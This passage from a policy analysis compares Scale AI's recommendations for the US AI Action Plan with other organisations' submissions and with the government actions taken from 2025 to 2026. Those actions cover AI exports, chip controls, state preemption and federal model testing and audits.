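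Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, Omaar proposed a National Data Foundation, the closest parallel to the reserve. Omaar modelled it on the National Science Foundation, which funds research. The new foundation would pay for large datasets in fields such as healthcare, energy and manufacturing, make federal data easier for AI to use, and support technologies that let organisations share sensitive data without exposing it. It would also help companies, researchers and agencies pool their data.

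The main difference is that Scale wanted to collect and prepare government data, while Omaar also wanted to fund the creation of new data, including in the private sector. For a power line across federal land, for example, Scale's reserve would gather the environmental surveys that agencies already had. Omaar's foundation could also pay to survey land that nobody had studied. Omaar contrasted the foundation with Britain's planned National Data Library, which would organise existing public data.

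The Center is a think tank and does not sell data labelling, so its proposal is some evidence that the case for public spending on data does not depend on Scale's commercial interest. But the proposal does not support a central store, because a foundation can fund datasets that stay with the organisations that made them. Omaar gave no budget and did not say how the foundation would choose between competing projects.

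### State laws, copyright and energy

Google and IBM wanted broader relief from state laws than OpenAI did. Google asked for preemption of state laws affecting the most advanced models, whether or not a developer cooperated with the federal government. IBM wanted Congress to override state AI laws generally, perhaps with modest federal transparency requirements. OpenAI proposed relief only for companies that joined its voluntary scheme. Lehane supported the case for relief by citing 781 state AI bills in early 2025. Like Wang's count for 2024, this figure covers bills rather than laws.

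Omaar suggested that AISI could reduce conflict between state laws, without overriding any state, by studying how AI systems perform in actual use. States would then have better evidence for their laws and less reason to write conflicting ones.

On copyright, OpenAI and Google both defended fair use, the doctrine that allows some use of copyrighted work without permission. Lehane argued that if Chinese developers could use any data while American companies lost fair use, the race for AI would be "effectively over". His argument overlooks paying for licences, which the News/Media Alliance, a group of more than 2,000 media organisations, proposed in its submission, according to Just Security. Google objected that licence negotiations can be long and unpredictable. Licensing would also raise costs, but it would not cut American companies off from the data. Anthropic made no request about copyright,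 even though authors and music publishers were already suing it over training data.

Anthropic expected a single training run to need about five gigawatts of power by 2027 and wanted the United States to build 50 more gigawatts for AI by then. Google cited a projection that AI data centres worldwide would need nearly 40 more gigawatts between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI proposed a National Transmission Highway Act to build power lines, fibre and gas pipelines, and also proposed zones where AI infrastructure would get faster permits.

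### Which requests were common

IFP's database shows roughly how typical these requests were. The think tank sorted the recommendations into 20 topics, and a recommendation could fall under more than one. Of the 4,784 recommendations from organisations, 1,129 (24%) concerned infrastructure, 476 (10%) government procurement and 194 (4%) export controls. The export control recommendations came from at most 194 of the 721 organisations (27%), so most organisations did not raise the dispute over chips, though it was important to the companies involved.

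Scale's reliance on NIST was more common. Among the recommendations that assigned work to a particular body, about 8% named NIST or AISI, more than any other office. "Data and IP" was also one of the three most popular topics, but IFP included copyright in that category, so its popularity is weak evidence of support for a data reserve.

The IAPP analysed 755 comments from organisations and found frequent requests for AI education, energy infrastructure and cooperation between government and business. Many organisations also asked for copyright guidance, a national privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses. Scale's summary covered workforce skills and, briefly, regulatory guardrails, but not copyright or privacy. The IAPP did not publish counts for these themes or explain how it identified them, and it may have paid particular attention to privacy because its members are privacy professionals.

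### How far the requests followed each company's business

Most of the companies asked for policies that would help them sell their products. OpenAI wanted faster approval for AI tools. Google, a major cloud provider, opposed a rule that burdened cloud providers. It also asked the government to act against restrictive licensing and bundling. Such action would help it compete for agencies that already relied on another supplier. IBM favoured shared platforms and open models, both of which it offers. Meta, which releases the weights of its Llama models, urged agencies to use open models wherever possible, according to PYMNTS.

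Commercial interest also helps explain some of the differences. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train large models that need a lot of electricity, so all three made detailed energy proposals. Scale needs far less power. It could benefit from stricter copyright rules if AI companies responded by buying more newly written training material, but it would lose if those rules made its customers spend less overall.

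A company's request is more persuasive as disinterested advice if it would burden the company itself. The clearest example among these submissions is Anthropic's support for required testing if the evidence justified it. But a large developer can afford compulsory tests more easily than a small competitor can, and tighter chip controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. None of the recommendations in Scale's summary would clearly burden Scale.

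Nonprofits can also have an incentive to ask the government to support their own line of work, much as Scale did with data and evaluations. The ARC Prize Foundation, which creates AI benchmarks, asked for a federal benchmarking hub and support for independent benchmarking organisations (Wagner, 2025).

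## What the government adopted and did, July 2025 to December 2026

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with more than 90 recommended actions for federal agencies. The plan includes most of Scale's general aims but neither of the company's two most specific proposals, the National AI Data Reserve and an agentic programme at every agency. Over the next 17 months, the Commerce Department built an export programme close to the one Scale wanted, but federal testing of AI models became much less voluntary than the arrangement Scale had favoured.

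### The plan compared with Scale's requests

The table covers requests from both the submission and Wang's April 2025 testimony. It uses the copy of the plan in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), part of a database of AI laws and policies.

| What Scale wanted | Result | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Faster federal adoption | Match | Language models for staff, shared purchasing tools and pilots in public services |
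| An agentic programme at every agency within a year | Absent | No such programme or deadline |
| AI-ready government data | Partial match | AI-ready scientific datasets and secure access to some restricted data |
| National AI Data Reserve | Absent | No central store for agencies' AI programmes |
| More resources for test and evaluation | Partial match | New tasks for NIST and CAISI, but no sum of money |
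| American AI for allies | Match | A programme to export complete packages of AI technology |
| Better enforcement of export controls | Match | Location checks on chips and more monitoring abroad |
| A review of existing controls before new ones | Absent | New controls on components of chipmaking machines |
| Regulation by use, with one federal standard | Partial match | Standards for particular sectors and financial pressure on states, but no preemption |
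| A workforce with AI skills | Match | AI training in federal education and job programmes |

The White House wanted agencies to provide advanced language models, and training in them, to all employees whose work could benefit. A permit officer would then have a chatbot, whereas Wang had wanted an AI agent to assemble the permit file while the officer supervised. The plan came closer to Wang's proposal only for the Defense Department, which was to list priority workflows for automation and move each one permanently to AI once the automation succeeded. It set no deadline for this.

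The data proposals were narrower than Scale's. The White House wanted the world's largest and best AI-ready scientific datasets, and warned that other countries had "raced ahead of us" in collecting such data. It proposed secure computing environments at the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department for work with restricted federal data, and an online portal as a "front door" to that data. These were the plan's closest equivalent to the reserve, but they would give approved users access to restricted data, whereas Scale wanted one hub to supply every agency's AI programmes. The plan also called for more agencies to join PermitAI, an Energy Department project that applies AI to environmental reviews. Wang had given faster permits as an example of what the reserve could do, so the government was already pursuing one of its proposed uses without it.

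The White House told OSTP to ask the public which federal rules hindered AI. Scale had also wanted agencies to look for gaps in regulation and fill them, which could mean new rules. The plan recommended limiting some federal AI funding to states whose rules might undermine that funding, while leaving states free to pass "prudent laws".

### Why a match does not show influence

Two days after the plan appeared, Scale AI wrote that many of its pillars "closely reflect" the company's recommendations. Scale did not mention Protect or the data reserve. Anthropic also said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission, citing energy permits, procurement and CAISI's work. Both companies could be right, because they had asked for many of the same things, but neither statement is evidence that the White House would have written a different plan without their submissions.

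Scale's unusual proposals are a better test of its influence. Few respondents wanted anything like a National AI Data Reserve, so if the plan had included one, that would have been fairly good evidence that Scale influenced it. The requests that did match the plan were mostly common ones. Scale may still have strengthened the case for a popular idea, or persuaded officials in meetings that left no public record.

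Academic research supports this caution. Tran and colleagues cite Carpenter's argument that a rule matching one group's preferences does not show that the group captured the regulator. They also review studies that used computers to compare large numbers of comments with final rules and found at best weak associations between requests and outcomes. In another study they cite, 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations, a standard that Scale's unsourced spending figures would not have met.

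Tran and colleagues do not list the 40 dockets behind their 2,664 comments, but the Action Plan request is very probably one of them. They downloaded comments in bulk from NITRD, which hosts the plan's archive, and removed references to the executive order that commissioned the plan. They also reproduce a form letter attacking OpenAI and Google for their "recent demand" for copyright exemptions. Of the 13,698 comments they collected, they discarded 10,452 as too short, most of them from individuals, as one would expect if the plan's 10,068 mostly very short responses were included. The study measures the evidence that commenters cited, not the effect on policy, so it cannot show whether Scale had any influence.

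### The exports programme

Of the government's later actions, those on exports came closest to Scale's advice. On the day the plan came out, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, directing the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American AI abroad. The plan had listed hardware, models, software, applications and standards for export. The order added data pipelines and labelling, which is Scale's business.

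The department asked for comments on the programme in October 2025, and Scale replied on 12 December, according to Scale AI's *Setting the Global AI Standard* (2025). In its full response, Scale divided the AI stack into compute, data, models and applications, and asked the department to treat models and applications as separate layers. An application for handling permits could then use whichever model did the job best, and a tutoring application could use a different one. Scale thought the chips would probably have to be American, but the data might come from the customer's own government.

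Scale AI also asked for flexible consortia, with members chosen to suit each project. The department began with a more rigid approach, inviting groups in April 2026 to propose full packages in advance, as the title of the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) indicates. It had received 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

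*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported that the department named the first 33 consortia in November. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term for AI that a September 2026 executive order told agencies to use. American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and the sellers get faster export reviews. A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, is much closer to what Scale had wanted because it lets companies apply for single deals without offering the whole stack.

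Including data labelling does not guarantee Scale any work, because a consortium can choose another data supplier. Salesforce's package, for example, relies on Informatica for data governance.

It is also unclear how much the programme adds. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned against using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Scale's own comments give this concern some support. The company wrote that most projects would not need government financing, and it was already working for Qatar's government and contributing to Oman's national language model. Scale argued that diplomatic backing mattered more than money. The programme offers such backing, but a fair test would be whether American companies win contracts they would otherwise have lost to Chinese competitors.

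The January 2025 diffusion rule would have capped Qatar's chip imports. In late November 2026, however, the U.S. government agreed to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

### Chips and China

The government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July, shortly before the Action Plan. Anthropic objected that no chip made in China matched the H20's memory bandwidth, which limits how much computing a model can do while working on an answer. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government.

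A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent time on the same chip in a data centre in another country. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted chip exports to overseas data centres that supplied large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau saw a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters were exempt in those five countries if they met reporting requirements.

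The same rule formally repealed the diffusion rule, which the government had never enforced. The new rule serves Scale's aim of better enforcement by closing a gap in older controls. But a licence requirement can also delay sales to countries that the government might otherwise want to reach through the exports programme, which shows the tension in Scale's advice. The exemption reduces that problem for American cloud companies but not for local ones.

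### Scientific data and the Genesis Mission

In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the government's largest data project. He directed the Energy Department to build a research platform that combines federal supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI agents. Like the data reserve, the platform would bring together data from many sources and prepare it for AI. But it is for science, so it would do little to help an agency process benefit claims or plan a military operation.

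In comments to OSTP meant to inform the mission, Scale AI asked the government to fund AI-ready datasets, including their upkeep, as a main budget item and to pay for shared benchmarks and reference tasks. Such tests would be useful for comparing models. If two laboratories each claim that their model predicts the properties of new materials, testing both models against the same unpublished measurements would show which predicts better.

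Scale also wanted the government to recognise annotators as part of the scientific workforce. As evidence of the economic value of their work, it cited an Oxford Economics study that it had commissioned. Tran and colleagues found that about half of business comments cited the business's own material, but a commissioned study is still weaker support than an independent one.

### AI agents in government

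Wang's one-year deadline for agentic programmes would have passed in April 2026, counting from his testimony. Some agencies acted in that time. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, made AI agents available to all its staff in December 2025. But a few examples fall far short of a programme at every agency.

Shared testing of these products was also at an early stage. *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers* (Smith, 2026) reported that in late July 2026 the Commerce Department's National AI Center was planning to work on evaluating AI for government use with the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies. Suppliers' claims are a poor substitute for such evaluations. Stan reported that Salesforce told customers its technology supported work in all 15 Cabinet departments, but the company sells much besides AI agents, so the figure is weak evidence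 of how many departments use them.

### State laws

Congress resisted the single federal standard that Scale wanted. In July 2025, three weeks before the Action Plan, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Anthropic had opposed the moratorium as "too blunt an instrument", though it also preferred a national standard, one that would require developers to report on their safety testing.

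In December 2025 Trump turned to an executive order. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so companies must still obey the state laws that cover them unless a court blocks those laws or Congress overrides them. The order therefore did not give companies the single standard that Scale wanted.

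### From voluntary tests to external audits

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Lutnick thus kept the institute, as Scale and Anthropic had wanted. In July Scale said it had worked with CAISI on common evaluation criteria and served as a voluntary testing platform for developers.

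The government then took a larger role itself. CAISI made wider testing agreements with developers in May 2026, and in June Trump ordered a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in the online journal Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system.

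This is very different from Scale's agreement of February 2025, which let developers decide whether the government saw their results. By the summer of 2026, a developer that declined to cooperate had reason to fear losing the right to sell its model. Officials no longer have to wait for a company to share bad news, but they have great power over a release. The news site The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to publish information about the framework. This made it hard for outsiders to judge whether officials were using that power fairly.

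Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline follows from a voluntary accord the White House reached with companies in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline, so the auditors may start before they know exactly what to check. Auditing controls also differs from the model testing Scale sells. An auditor might confirm that a company restricts access to its model weights, for instance, without measuring whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

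### Scale after June 2025

In June 2025, before the plan came out, Meta invested about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Wang left to lead Meta's new work on superintelligence. Jason Droege, Scale's chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive. Reuters reported that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to end its work with the company.

Meta's stake worsened Scale's conflict of interest as a tester. Scale could hardly present itself as an independent judge of Meta's models, and Meta's rivals have a reason not to show Scale their unreleased models.

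Government work became more important to Scale AI. In September 2025, the Defense Department's AI office signed an agreement with the company worth up to $100 million. By December 2025, Scale was describing its exports as two services: preparing governments' data for AI and building applications for them. Scale also continued to work on AI evaluation. In October 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis was testing new models on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions from Scale and the Center for AI Safety.
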